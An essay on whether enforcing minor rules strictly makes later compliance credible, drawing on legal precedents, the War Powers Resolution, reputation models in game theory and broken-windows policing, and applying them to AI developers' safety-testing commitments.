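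Volokh also recognizes that people will reject a good measure if they are too afraid of what may follow, and that some first steps are worth the risk. Nearly everybody wants a police force, for example, even though it could become the instrument of a police state. Someone who objects to paying three pence should therefore be able to explain how that would lead to the next demand.

### Authority built on small cases

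Precedents can also strengthen a rule or an institution. One of the Supreme Court's most famous precedents arose from a dispute over a minor job. In 1801, in the last days of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in Washington, but nobody delivered the signed commission before Jefferson took office. Jefferson's Secretary of State, James Madison, withheld it, and Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order Madison to hand it over.

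The Court was too weak to enforce an order against Jefferson's administration. His allies in Congress had abolished some federal judgeships and changed the Court's calendar so that it did not meet for more than a year. Madison did not even send a lawyer. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall found that Marbury had a right to his commission and that the law should give him a remedy. But Marbury had come directly to the Supreme Court under a statute that, as Marshall read it, gave the Court more power than the Constitution allowed. Marshall therefore refused to apply the statute and dismissed the case. He had claimed judicial review, the power of courts to disregard laws that conflict with the Constitution, without giving Jefferson an order he could defy.

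The Court had fared much worse with an expensive claim ten years earlier. In *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793), it held that a citizen of another state could sue Georgia over a debt. Georgia's lower house voted to hang anyone who tried to enforce the ruling, and the states soon overturned it with the Eleventh Amendment.

The European Court of Justice established the primacy of European law in a case about an unpaid electricity bill. After Italy nationalised its electricity companies in 1962 and merged them into one called ENEL, Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay his bill as a deliberate test. Arena (2018), in *How European Law Became Supreme*, puts the bill at 1,925 lire, about €22 in 2018. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), a colleague who supported the primacy of European law had urged Costa on, and Costa also refused to let ENEL's staff check his meter.

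Costa argued that the nationalisation broke the Treaty of Rome, which had founded the European Economic Community. The sum was so small that Italian law allowed no ordinary appeal from the small-claims court, and the Treaty obliged courts of last resort to refer such questions to the European judges. Italy's own Constitutional Court considered the dispute first, in March 1964, and held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the Treaty. In July, the European Court held the opposite in *Costa v ENEL*. It left the unpaid bill to the Italian courts, as *Le 15e jour*, a magazine of the University of Liège, explains, and Italy kept its electricity company. The principle that European law prevails over national law was not in the treaties then and, according to *Costa and the Primacy of Union Law*, is still not there today. (Governments acknowledged it in a declaration attached to the Treaty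 of Lisbon, which EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* lists alongside the judgment.)

Low stakes helped in both cases because the government that might have resisted the new principle lost nothing by it, since Madison kept the commission and Italy kept ENEL. Defying a court is politically damaging, and few governments would risk that damage over a justice of the peace or €22. By the time something valuable was at stake, judges could cite the principle as existing law. Madison had warned about this process in 1785, though here courts gained the power instead of a church.

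These cases can also make the method look more reliable than it is. Judicial review predates Marshall, since the Court had already considered in 1796 whether a tax on carriages was constitutional. After *Marbury*, by the usual count, the Court struck down no other act of Congress until *Dred Scott* in 1857, a pro-slavery ruling that much of the country refused to accept. Italy's Constitutional Court did not accept until 1984 that ordinary Italian judges should set aside national laws that conflicted with European law. Small claims of authority that everybody ignored are also unlikely to appear in textbooks. Neither case showed that a government would obey when doing so would hurt its interests, which is the problem that game theorists study with models of reputation.

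### How silence changes a constitution

A government can also gain authority without going to court, if the people who could object let a practice continue. American lawyers call such a practice a gloss on the Constitution, meaning it helps settle what an unclear text permits. The idea comes from Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War.

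Frankfurter accepted that a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" could count as precedent if Congress had long known about it and never questioned it. He compared Truman's case with one from 1915, in which the Court had let presidents withdraw public land from sale because they had done so 252 times in 80 years. Truman's lawyers had only three comparable seizures, all from the second half of 1941. Three isolated cases were clearly too few, but Frankfurter didn't say how many would have been enough.

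*NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) concerned a much longer practice. The Constitution lets a president fill posts without the Senate's consent during "the Recess of the Senate". Presidents had come to use short breaks within a session as well as the long break between sessions. They had made thousands of appointments during the short breaks, counting military ones, and the Court accepted the practice. Justice Antonin Scalia compared this to letting a squatter acquire land because the owner failed to complain.

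But the Court rejected the three appointments before it, which President Barack Obama had made in January 2012. Senators had been holding brief sessions every three days, often with one senator opening and closing the meeting in a nearly empty chamber. Senate leaders had started doing this in 2007 to stop President George W. Bush from making appointments during breaks. The Court treated the sessions as real, which left a break of only three days, too short to count as a recess. The case is unusually good evidence for routine enforcement, because the Senate's objection took only a few minutes a week and decided the outcome.

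Silence can also be poor evidence of consent. Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison argue in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (2012) that members of Congress often have little reason to defend Congress's powers, especially against a president of their own party. Even when a majority objects, the president can veto its bill. A rule that treats silence as agreement therefore favours the president, who can act alone.

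### The 60-day limit on war

Congress tried to solve this problem with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, during the Vietnam War. It designed the resolution so that a war would end if Congress did nothing. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces within 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to leave safely.

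Presidents quickly found a weakness in the 60-day limit, which runs from a report that the president makes, or should have made, under one subsection. Only Gerald Ford has cited that subsection, in 1975, for an operation that was already over. Other presidents have reported "consistent with" the Resolution, which lets them avoid admitting that the clock is running. In 1983, a Supreme Court decision in an immigration case also made it doubtful that Congress could order troops home by a resolution the president could not veto.

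The longer operations since then have produced a series of reasons why the limit did not apply:

| Year | Operation | The administration's position | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Marines in Lebanon | Would not concede that the clock had started | Passed a law stating that it had, and authorised 18 months |
| 1993 | Fighting in Somalia | The clashes were only intermittent | Cut off most funding from the end of March 1994 |
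| 1999 | Bombing over Kosovo | Congress had approved by paying for it | The House tied on a vote to approve |
| 2011 | Bombing of Libya | The operation fell short of "hostilities" | The House refused to approve it and refused to cut off money |
| 2025 | Strikes on suspected drug boats | The boats could not endanger US forces | The Senate rejected attempts to stop the strikes |
| 2026 | War on Iran | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities | The House voted to end the war |

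The Kosovo argument was awkward because, under the Resolution, a vote for money does not count as approval unless Congress specifically says so. The Libya argument was more ambitious. American aircraft were still dropping bombs after the 60 days, but Harold Koh, the State Department's senior lawyer, told the Senate that these were not "hostilities" because the mission, the danger to Americans, the risk of escalation and the force used were all limited. Koh relied partly on how earlier administrations had read the word, beginning with a letter from 1975. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed, but Obama sided with Koh. In 2025, Donald Trump's administration defended strikes on people who could not shoot back by using the same idea that danger to American forces was what mattered.

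The war on Iran was much larger. It began on 28 February 2026, and the deadline for Congress to approve it fell on 1 May. That day, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April (Axios, *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"*, 2026). Yet *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Trump made clear in the same letter that the war might be far from over. American ships were still blockading Iranian ports, and *Explainer-Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?* (Zengerle, 2026) also reported continuing attacks.

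Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported that the administration planned to restart the 60-day clock if fighting resumed. In July, Trump notified Congress of new strikes, and critics quoted in Wilkins's *'Not How It Works'* (2026) denied that this gave him another 60 days. If it did, a president could fight for 59 days, pause, and begin again. Finucane and Bridgeman concluded in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) that Trump had defied Congress and that Congress needed to act more firmly.

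This record meets one test of claim (a), because government lawyers defended later operations by pointing to earlier ones. It is weaker evidence that presidents gradually lost respect for the limit. Nixon thought it unconstitutional from the beginning, as did several of his successors, and that objection may explain both the small evasions and the large ones. The limit has also had some influence. The invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 ended within 60 days, and both Presidents Bush asked Congress to vote before attacking Iraq.

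Congress did object, and in Lebanon and Somalia it got part of what it wanted, though earlier objections might have helped. Its main difficulty was that a binding objection needs two-thirds of both houses to survive a veto, whereas the Senate could hold its three-day sessions without anyone's approval. The votes on Iran may still matter later. Zengerle counted eleven resolutions considered by June 2026, and under Frankfurter's test a future president will find it hard to claim that Congress never questioned the war.

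### Rules that nobody enforces

In some legal systems, a rule that nobody enforces can lose its legal force, a doctrine called desuetude. Roman jurists accepted it. Scottish courts apply it to acts the Scottish Parliament passed before 1707, if people have also openly done the opposite for a long time. English courts reject it. In 1818, Abraham Thornton, who was accused of murder, demanded trial by combat, and the judges had to agree that this medieval right still existed. His accuser declined to fight, Thornton went free, and Parliament abolished trial by battle the next year.

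Most American courts follow the English rule that a statute stays in force even if it has long gone unenforced. The main exception is West Virginia, where courts can refuse to apply a criminal statute if people have openly violated it for a long time, the state has had a conspicuous policy of ignoring the violations, and the banned conduct is not wrong in itself. The usual argument for this doctrine, called desuetude, is fairness, since a prosecutor who revives a forgotten law can single out one person from among thousands who all thought it no longer applied.

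But old rules can also be worth reviving. Laws from 1872 and 1873 prohibited restaurants in Washington from refusing to serve black customers. Officials stopped enforcing them, and the city's restaurants became segregated. In 1950, a cafeteria refused to serve the civil rights campaigner Mary Church Terrell and others. The Supreme Court ruled in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953) that decades of neglect had not repealed the laws. If an official had reinterpreted the laws in 1900 to permit segregation, the case would have been harder to win.

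International law gives governments more reason to object promptly, because much of it comes from what states do and accept as lawful. If a country claims control over too much of the sea and nobody protests, its claim may become law through acquiescence. Since 1979, the United States has run a programme to prevent this. American ships and aircraft pass through the disputed areas, and diplomats send written protests. In the 2023 financial year, American forces challenged 29 claims by 17 claimants.

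The United States challenges maritime claims made by friends as well as rivals. In April 2021, an American destroyer sailed near India's Lakshadweep Islands to contest India's demand for prior consent to military exercises in the surrounding waters. The dispute wasn't worth a quarrel by itself, but challenging friends too makes each operation easier to present as routine.

The programme's best result came in the Black Sea. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were passing through Soviet territorial waters. The following year, the two governments agreed that warships could make such passages without giving notice. Similar operations in the South China Sea have not persuaded China to abandon its claims there, but they may have helped keep other countries from accepting those claims. The 1988 collision also shows that low stakes can rise quickly when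 the other side resists.

### When settled practice deserves respect

Madison eventually accepted a precedent he had opposed. In 1791, as a member of Congress, he argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a national bank. Congress created one anyway, and it operated for twenty years. As president in 1815, Madison vetoed a plan for a second bank because he thought it badly designed, but he dropped the constitutional objection. He thought "repeated recognitions under varied circumstances" by every branch of government, along with signs of public agreement, had settled that question. In 1816, he signed a better-designed bill for a second bank.

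Madison had a theory that made this consistent. In *Federalist* No. 37, he had written that new laws remain obscure until discussion and court decisions have "liquidated", or clarified, their meaning. William Baude reconstructs the theory in *Constitutional Liquidation* (2019) and defends it as a way to settle disputes that the text leaves open. According to Baude, practice can settle meaning only if the text was unclear, if officials adopted the practice deliberately after arguing about whether it was constitutional, and if the dispute ended with the losing side giving in and the public approving.

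Silence alone does not meet these conditions. They exclude a practice that nobody noticed or that contradicts a clear text, and they would not validate the recent readings of "hostilities", which many members of Congress still reject. They also give opponents time to learn from experience. The bank's opponents could watch it work for twenty years before deciding whether to keep opposing it. But the conditions give people who dislike a new practice a strong reason to object early, because even a fair-minded opponent may feel bound by the result once the argument is over, as Madison did.

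Settled precedents do not always last. The Supreme Court upheld the Second Bank of the United States in 1819, but in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter and called mere precedent "a dangerous source of authority".

A rule can also recover from a breach. George Washington retired after two terms as president, Jefferson did the same on principle, and for well over a century nobody served a third. Politicians defended this custom when it was under little threat. In 1875, amid talk of another term for Ulysses Grant, the House of Representatives voted 233 to 18 that departing from it would be unwise and unpatriotic. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom in 1940, when war in Europe gave him a plausible reason, and won again in 1944. His exception did not destroy the rule. Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment in 1947, and by 1951 enough states had ratified it to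 make the two-term limit binding law. It helped that the breach was easy to recognise, because anyone could count the terms, and that the Republicans, whom Roosevelt had beaten four times, had just won control of Congress.

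## Does keeping a rule when it is cheap show that it will be kept when it is costly?

Claim (b) is that early compliance helps observers predict later compliance. But as in *Marbury v. Madison*, complying may have been too easy to tell them much. We can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to measure how serious this weakness is.

Suppose observers think there is a 30 percent chance that a developer is truly committed to its testing rule and will test on time whatever the cost. Otherwise it is an opportunist, which complies only when that suits it. Call the chance that it is committed *p*, and let *q* be the chance that an opportunist would also have tested on time. If the developer tests on time, observers should now believe that it is committed with probability

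*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The numerator is the probability that the developer is committed and tests on time, and the denominator is the probability that a developer of either kind tests on time. If every opportunist would comply, *q* is 1 and the belief that the developer is committed stays at 0.30. If only a quarter of opportunists would comply, the belief rises to 0.63. When compliance requires no sacrifice, opportunists comply too, so observers learn nothing from it, however often they see it.

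| Chance that an opportunist complies | Belief after one punctual test | Belief after four |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that an opportunist makes a new decision each time. An easy-to-keep rule about testing dates probably belongs near the top of the table. Observers would learn more from one test that delayed a profitable launch than from a year of routine tests.

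Breaches can be more informative than compliance. Even a committed developer is sometimes late. Suppose a committed developer tests on time in 90 percent of cases and an opportunist does so in 75 percent. A punctual test then raises the probability that a developer is committed only from 0.30 to 0.34, while a late one lowers it to 0.15. Harmless breaches therefore help show which companies to trust. But pressing every company to test on time makes opportunists more likely to comply, which moves *q* towards 1. For judging trustworthiness, a public list of when each company tested without prompting is therefore more useful than a successful complaint.

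### The chain store's problem

The enforcer also has a reputation. A regulator may object to a late test mainly so that companies expect objections later, when breaches are dangerous. Economists have studied this kind of toughness using a story about shops.

In *The chain store paradox*, the economist Reinhard Selten (1978) imagined a chain with branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war. A price war hurts the rival but costs the chain more than sharing would. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

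Selten showed that a chain store cannot deter later rivals by fighting early ones if everybody is rational and knows that everybody else is. In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival knows this and opens. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain will share the market in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens and the chain never fights. On this logic, enforcing rules in small matters is pointless, since everyone already knows how the enforcer will behave in the last case.

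Two 1982 papers in the *Journal of Economic Theory* showed that a little doubt about the chain's preferences overturns this conclusion. In one of them, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the rivals suspect that the chain might be "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. A "weak" chain has the ordinary preference for sharing. In one version, a rival gains 0.5 if the chain shares, loses 0.5 if the chain fights, and gets nothing by staying out. A weak chain loses 1 in a price war, gets nothing by sharing, and earns more than 1 in every town where no rival appears.

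With *n* towns left, including the current one, a rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the chain is strong is above (1/2)^*n*. The cut-off is 6.25 percent with four towns left and below one in a thousand with ten left, so even a very slight suspicion that the chain is strong can keep rivals out when many towns remain.

Suppose the rivals begin with a 10 percent suspicion that the chain is strong. While many towns remain, even a weak chain would fight, because sharing a market once would reveal its weakness and bring in all the later rivals. This makes *q* equal to 1, so the rivals' suspicion stays at 10 percent. They stay out because they expect a fight, even though they think the chain is probably only pretending to prefer one.

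When only three towns are left, protecting the reputation is worth less. A rival now opens, and a weak chain responds with a price war only one time in three. If the rivals see a price war, their suspicion that the chain isn't weak rises to 25 percent, and a second price war in the next town raises it to 50 percent. They can finally learn from a price war because a weak chain might have given way instead. In the last town, a weak chain always gives way.

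Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern under different assumptions. Their chain always loses money in a price war, but its rivals believe there is a small chance that it fights or shares the market out of fixed habit. It fights early rivals and starts to share only as the end approaches. They also found that a reputation is worth more if its owner will have more chances to use it, and sooner. They mention a possible real case from the early twentieth century, when shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines did this to frighten later competitors, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

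The two models are a good argument for enforcing rules early. An objection that isn't worth the trouble by itself can be worthwhile if it prevents later breaches, and the enforcer doesn't need to convince anyone that it enjoys conflict. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the point that rivals may stay out of the market even if each knows the chain store is weak, as long as they aren't sure the others know it.

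In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain that shares even one market with a rival permanently loses its reputation for being strong. This resembles the view that a single tolerated exception ruins a rule, but it follows from the model's assumption that strong chains never give way. If strong chains sometimes spared a harmless rival, sharing one market would be much weaker evidence that a chain was weak. Similarly, if everyone knew that a regulator was relaxed about a week's delay but severe about hidden test results, it could ignore the delay without looking weak.

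The fight can also be expensive. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson give the rival a reputation too. Each side then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even when both are almost certain to lose money for a while. A company that wants to discourage regulation in general might resist a complaint about a late test much harder than the test deserves, so an enforcer who picks a small case because it looks cheap may spend more than expected.

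### Waiting for the big prize

Unlike a chain store fighting a price war, a company that keeps an easy promise gives up almost nothing, so a dishonest company can easily imitate an honest one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. For example, a spy who sends reports may be working for the other side. Such a spy has good reason to send accurate reports at first, since nobody would believe a lie from an untested source. The spy deceives when the matter is important enough to be worth losing all future trust.

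A simple example shows how much this weakens claim (b). Suppose an opportunist can break a promise only once, because nobody will trust it afterwards. In five successive years, a breach would earn it $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $16 million. In each of the first four years it can earn more by waiting, so it keeps the promise four times and breaks it in the fifth year. Every opportunist in this position does the same. Observers therefore enter the fifth year knowing no more about whether it is committed than they did at the start, and they are less safe than they would be with no record if they mistake the clean record for evidence of commitment.

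The most expensive promises in frontier safety policies apply only once a model is very capable, which is also when releasing it is likely to be most profitable. A developer that would abandon its policy at that point still has good reason to follow it until then, so early compliance is weak evidence that the developer will comply later.

Some opportunists are less patient. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak chain that cares too little about the future gives way to the first rival. Similarly, a company that is short of cash, or whose managers expect to leave soon, might break even a rule that costs little to follow. Checking compliance early can therefore help observers identify careless and impatient companies, but patient opportunists, which can do more damage later, will still pass.

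While an opportunist pretends, however, others benefit from its good conduct. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives the example of a board that fills a post, such as chair of a trade union club, in each of five periods. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per period. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its views. If the board were filling the post for only one period, it would choose the dull candidate.

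Over five periods, the board does better with the effective candidate, from whom it can expect a total payoff of about 4.2, against 2.5 from the dull one. If the effective candidate disagrees with the board, he still follows its policy for the first three periods to keep the job. He follows it with probability one half in the fourth period and acts on his own preference in the fifth. The board's belief that he agrees with it stays at one in three through the third period, then rises to one half if he follows the policy in the fourth.

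This is an advantage of enforcing rules early, but only if the last period is no more important than the others and the board can replace the chairman as soon as he misbehaves. Several years of well-conducted safety tests would do little to make up for one catastrophic, irreversible release.

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) names two benefits of making people care about their reputations. The discipline effect is that bad advisers behave better, and the sorting effect is that clients find out which advisers are bad. The two can conflict. If fear of losing trust makes every opportunist behave perfectly, observers can't tell the opportunists from anyone else. Strict early enforcement mostly adds to the discipline effect, but claim (b) depends on the sorting effect.

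Morris also found a harmful effect on honest people. A financial adviser may sincerely think a client should buy a certain share, but if dishonest advisers always recommend that share because they have a surplus to sell, the honest one may keep quiet to avoid looking like them. If honest advisers care enough about their future influence, the client gets no useful advice from anybody. Under a strict testing rule, a committed developer might similarly test an almost obsolete model on the promised date because waiting a few days for the new one would look like an excuse. Morris found that any of the three effects can outweigh the others, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether more pressure is better.

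### Can small stakes expose a deceiver?

Sobel's problem is worst when a deceiver gains a lot by waiting. If the stakes rise more slowly, some deceivers will give themselves away while a betrayal is still fairly harmless. Joel Watson studied this in two papers, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In both, two partners don't know whether they can trust each other, and either can end the partnership by betraying the other. Watson found that partners who want to cooperate can do so indefinitely if they start with small projects and move to larger ones. In the 2002 paper, they fix the schedule in advance. The 1999 paper also requires a schedule that they wouldn't later agree to change.

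*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who knows the facts and a client who makes the decisions. The client may be biased, and the adviser stops providing useful information as soon as the client acts on the bias. In one example with ten decisions, the adviser initially believes there is a 90 percent chance that the client is strongly biased.

In the adviser's best arrangement, each decision is four times as important as the one before, and the tenth carries three-quarters of the total stakes. A biased client behaves perfectly for the first six decisions, so the adviser's trust stays at 10 percent. From the seventh on, biased clients start to reveal their bias, and the adviser's trust in those who still behave well rises to 12.5 percent, then 25, and finally 50 before the last decision. By then, about eight in nine biased clients have revealed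 their bias, on decisions that together carried about a quarter of the stakes.

This result is much better for claim (b) than Sobel's spy, because of how fast the stakes grow. In this example they grow fourfold each time, so a biased client gains as much by betraying the adviser now as by waiting. If they grew faster, every biased client would wait, and good conduct would give the adviser no more reason to trust the client at the largest decision than at the start. Even so, half of the clients who reach the last decision with a clean record are biased and will betray the adviser then, when most of the total stakes are still to be decided. Atakan and colleagues also found that when the possible bias is small, the adviser does best by putting the most important decisions first.

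Experiments offer some support for raising the stakes gradually. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Maoliang Ye and colleagues put students in small groups. In each round, the students chose whether to pay a set amount into a joint project, which gave a return only if every member contributed. The researchers randomly assigned groups to start with a large amount, to start with a small amount that suddenly jumped to the large one, or to move up in steps. Once all the groups faced the large amount, those that had moved up in steps coordinated most successfully. Starting with a small amount was not enough to match their success if the amount then jumped.

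The students had little reason to deceive each other, however. Each gained by contributing if the others did, and the main obstacle was fear that someone would not. The result is therefore better evidence about companies that would follow a rule if they trusted their competitors to follow it than about a company waiting to cheat. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson came closer to testing the second case in an experiment published in 2006, in which pairs of players faced a real temptation to betray each other over two rounds. According to Atakan and colleagues, the results supported the prediction that players do best when the stakes are smaller in the first round. In a 2016 follow-up, players who could choose the stakes chose to start small.

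In all this work, somebody controls the stakes, as a bank does when it lends a new customer $1,000 before it lends $10,000. Nobody controls how quickly AI models become dangerous, so the stakes may not rise at the rate that best exposes dishonest developers. A regulator could imitate a gradual schedule by demanding more at first than the current danger requires, for example by asking for a week's delay to a launch now and a month's delay later. Opponents of strict enforcement could fairly complain about the wasted weeks, and the regulator would have to argue that what it learned about developers justified the delays.

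### Reputations wear away

Outsiders can check the date of a company's test more easily than its quality. They may see only that the company published a report, which could describe a month of careful work or an afternoon. In *Imperfect monitoring and impermanent reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that when observers get only unreliable evidence of what someone does, as they do here, that person can't indefinitely maintain a false reputation for acting against their own interests.

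Once observers trust an opportunist, a bad result from one careless test barely changes their opinion, because an honest company could get the same result through bad luck. The opportunist is therefore tempted to be careless. It eventually gives in, and the disappointing results accumulate until observers no longer attribute them to bad luck.

Suppose a committed developer's quarterly tests look satisfactory 95 percent of the time and a corner-cutter's 85 percent. Observers start out 90 percent confident that a developer is committed. Over ten years, a typical corner-cutter would produce six bad results in forty tests, and observers' confidence would fall to about 35 percent. For a committed developer with two bad results, it would rise to almost 99 percent.

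So observers do eventually identify an opportunist who keeps cutting corners, and they do so sooner if they record small breaches instead of forgiving and forgetting each one. But ten years is a long time in an industry whose products change completely within two. The theorem guarantees only that observers will learn the truth in the long run, and a disaster could happen first. It also means that a company can't earn trust once and keep it without giving observers new evidence. An inspector who could tell a careful test from a hurried one would speed up detection more than stricter deadlines would.

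### Rules people set for themselves

A developer that writes its own policy is like someone who has resolved to stop drinking, because both are tempted to break a rule they made themselves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that people keep such resolutions by treating each choice as a precedent for the next.

Ainslie starts from the premise that people greatly overvalue immediate rewards. In a simple version, the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Someone who can have 6 now or 10 tomorrow values the 10 at 10/2, or 5, and takes the 6. But if the same choice will return every three days, and this person believes that today's decision will also settle the next three, it is better to wait, because the four smaller rewards have a total present value of 8.96 and the four larger ones 9.16.

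A single drink therefore does harm beyond its direct effects. It makes the drinker less confident of refusing the next one, and without that confidence there is much less reason to refuse today. This is the clearest psychological mechanism for claim (a), that tolerated breaches cause larger ones. It also explains why people like rules with an obvious boundary. "No drinks" leaves less room for argument than "not too many", and "by 1 March" leaves less than "regularly".

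Ainslie also thought that personal rules have bad side effects. People can become more concerned with keeping a rule than with its purpose. After repeated lapses, they may give up on self-control in one part of life to protect their confidence in the rest.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole turned this idea into a reputation model in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), in which a person's observer is their own later self. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own willpower by their past behaviour. Someone who skips a run because of a bad knee may later remember only having skipped it. To avoid this, people may refuse even sensible exceptions. Bénabou and Tirole connect such overly rigid rules with miserliness, workaholism and anorexia.

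On this account, a rule becomes too rigid when nobody can later tell a good exception from a weak one. Companies forget reasons too, because staff leave and meetings go unrecorded. If a company wrote a dated explanation that outsiders could check, it could run a test late for a good reason without making the next delay easier to excuse. An escape clause written in advance could partly serve the same purpose. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study reputations for keeping one's word rather than for always taking the same action. A developer with such a reputation could presumably move a test without losing much trust, provided it announced the new date before the old one passed and then kept to it.

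Bénabou and Tirole's model also predicts that people who have behaved well under external constraints will achieve less self-control later, because they have learned little about their own willpower. If this applies to companies, a developer that tests on time only because a regulator keeps calling will have a clean record, but its staff won't know whether they would keep testing on time without the calls.

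### When early enforcement makes a rule credible

Early enforcement is most likely to build an enforcer's reputation if the enforcer will face many more cases, if the companies it might deal with later can see what it does, and if it has the resources to pursue a company that resists. This can be true even when the first breach is harmless. A regulator with twenty companies to supervise and years of work ahead has a good reason to insist on a small rule, though it has much less to gain if it may lose its powers after the next election.

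A company's record of keeping a rule is evidence of commitment only if an opportunistic company would have been noticeably less likely to keep it. Usually, this means the company must have given something up to comply, without being forced to. Giving up a month of revenue to finish a safety test would be fairly good evidence, although a patient opportunist might still accept that loss to win trust that is worth more.

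Reputation gives the least protection in the last round. A chain store stops fighting competitors when it has no more towns to defend. A company could reach the same point if it were about to build a system so powerful that it no longer needed anybody's trust, or if it would go bankrupt unless it released a dangerous model. An enforcer might also give way if the alternative were to shut down a company on which the whole economy depended. In these cases, a long history of strictness would matter less than whether somebody could still physically or legally stop the release.

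## What happened when police, schools, airlines and the EU enforced small rules strictly or leniently?

The chain store in Selten's story starts price wars in small towns so that later rivals stay away. American police forces and schools have punished minor offences partly for a similar reason, to deter more serious ones. Aviation regulators instead stopped penalising many small mistakes if pilots reported them. In 2003, the European Union's finance ministers went further and excused two large countries that had broken a budget rule. In each case, there is some evidence about what happened to serious violations afterwards.

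### Broken windows and policing

The best-known argument for enforcing minor rules is *Broken Windows*, an essay in The Atlantic by Kelling and Wilson (1982). They wrote that an unrepaired window "is a signal that no one cares", so people soon break the others. They argued that disorder could lead to crime in a similar way. Drunks, beggars and rowdy teenagers frighten residents, who stay indoors, avoid strangers and stop scolding other people's children. Robbers then expect nobody to interfere or call the police. An officer who deals with the drunks and beggars might therefore prevent later robberies.

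The essay offered thin evidence for this. It cited the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, who left one car in the Bronx and another in Palo Alto, California. Vandals attacked the Bronx car within ten minutes. Nobody touched the Palo Alto car for more than a week, until Zimbardo smashed part of it with a sledgehammer and passers-by joined in. The essay's main example was a foot-patrol experiment in Newark, New Jersey, which made residents feel safer but did not reduce crime. In *A Quarter Century of Broken Windows* (2006), an article for The American Interest, Wilson and Kelling regretted not labelling the link to serious crime as speculation.

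"Broken Windows" proposed a milder approach than many of the policies that followed. It described a Newark officer who let drunks sit on doorsteps but not lie down, and let people drink in side streets if they kept the bottles in paper bags. He worked out these rules with the people who used the street every day and arrested people who broke them.

In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested part of the theory in the Dutch city of Groningen. They arranged public places so that passers-by either did or did not notice that somebody had broken a rule, then secretly watched whether the passers-by broke a different one.

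| Breach that passers-by noticed | What they could do wrong | Did it without the earlier breach | Did it after noticing the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti next to a sign forbidding it | Litter with a flyer left on their bicycle | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a sign | Go through a closed entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts abandoned in a garage | Litter with a flyer left on their car | 30% | 58% |
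| The sound of illegal fireworks | Litter with a flyer left on their bicycle | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Steal a letter containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Steal a letter containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

Keizer and colleagues concluded that when people see that others have behaved improperly, they care less about behaving properly themselves, and so give more weight to their own convenience or gain. If this is right, tolerating a breach of one rule could also weaken unrelated rules. That would be a broader version of claim (a), that tolerated breaches cause larger ones.

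Later researchers found weaker effects. In 84 experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods, Volker (2017, *Revisiting Broken Windows*) found that signs of disorder mattered less than the Groningen results had suggested. Lanfear (2017, *Disorder in the Neighborhood*) recorded 2,786 reactions to letters containing $5 left near mailboxes in Seattle. Litter and graffiti made people less likely to post the letters, but Lanfear did not reproduce the increase in theft.

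Researchers in Munich tested whether wrecked bicycles next to a mailbox made passers-by more likely to steal a letter containing money. The bicycles raised the share who stole it from 10 to 21 percent when the letter contained €5, but made no difference when it contained €100. The numbers were small, but the result is a problem for supporters of early enforcement, who worry most about very profitable breaches.

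None of these experiments tested whether arresting people for minor offences prevents serious ones. New York's police tried this on a large scale after William Bratton became commissioner in 1994. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) reports that the city's arrest rate for minor offences rose by 55 percent between 1993 and 2013, while violent crime fell by about 72 percent.

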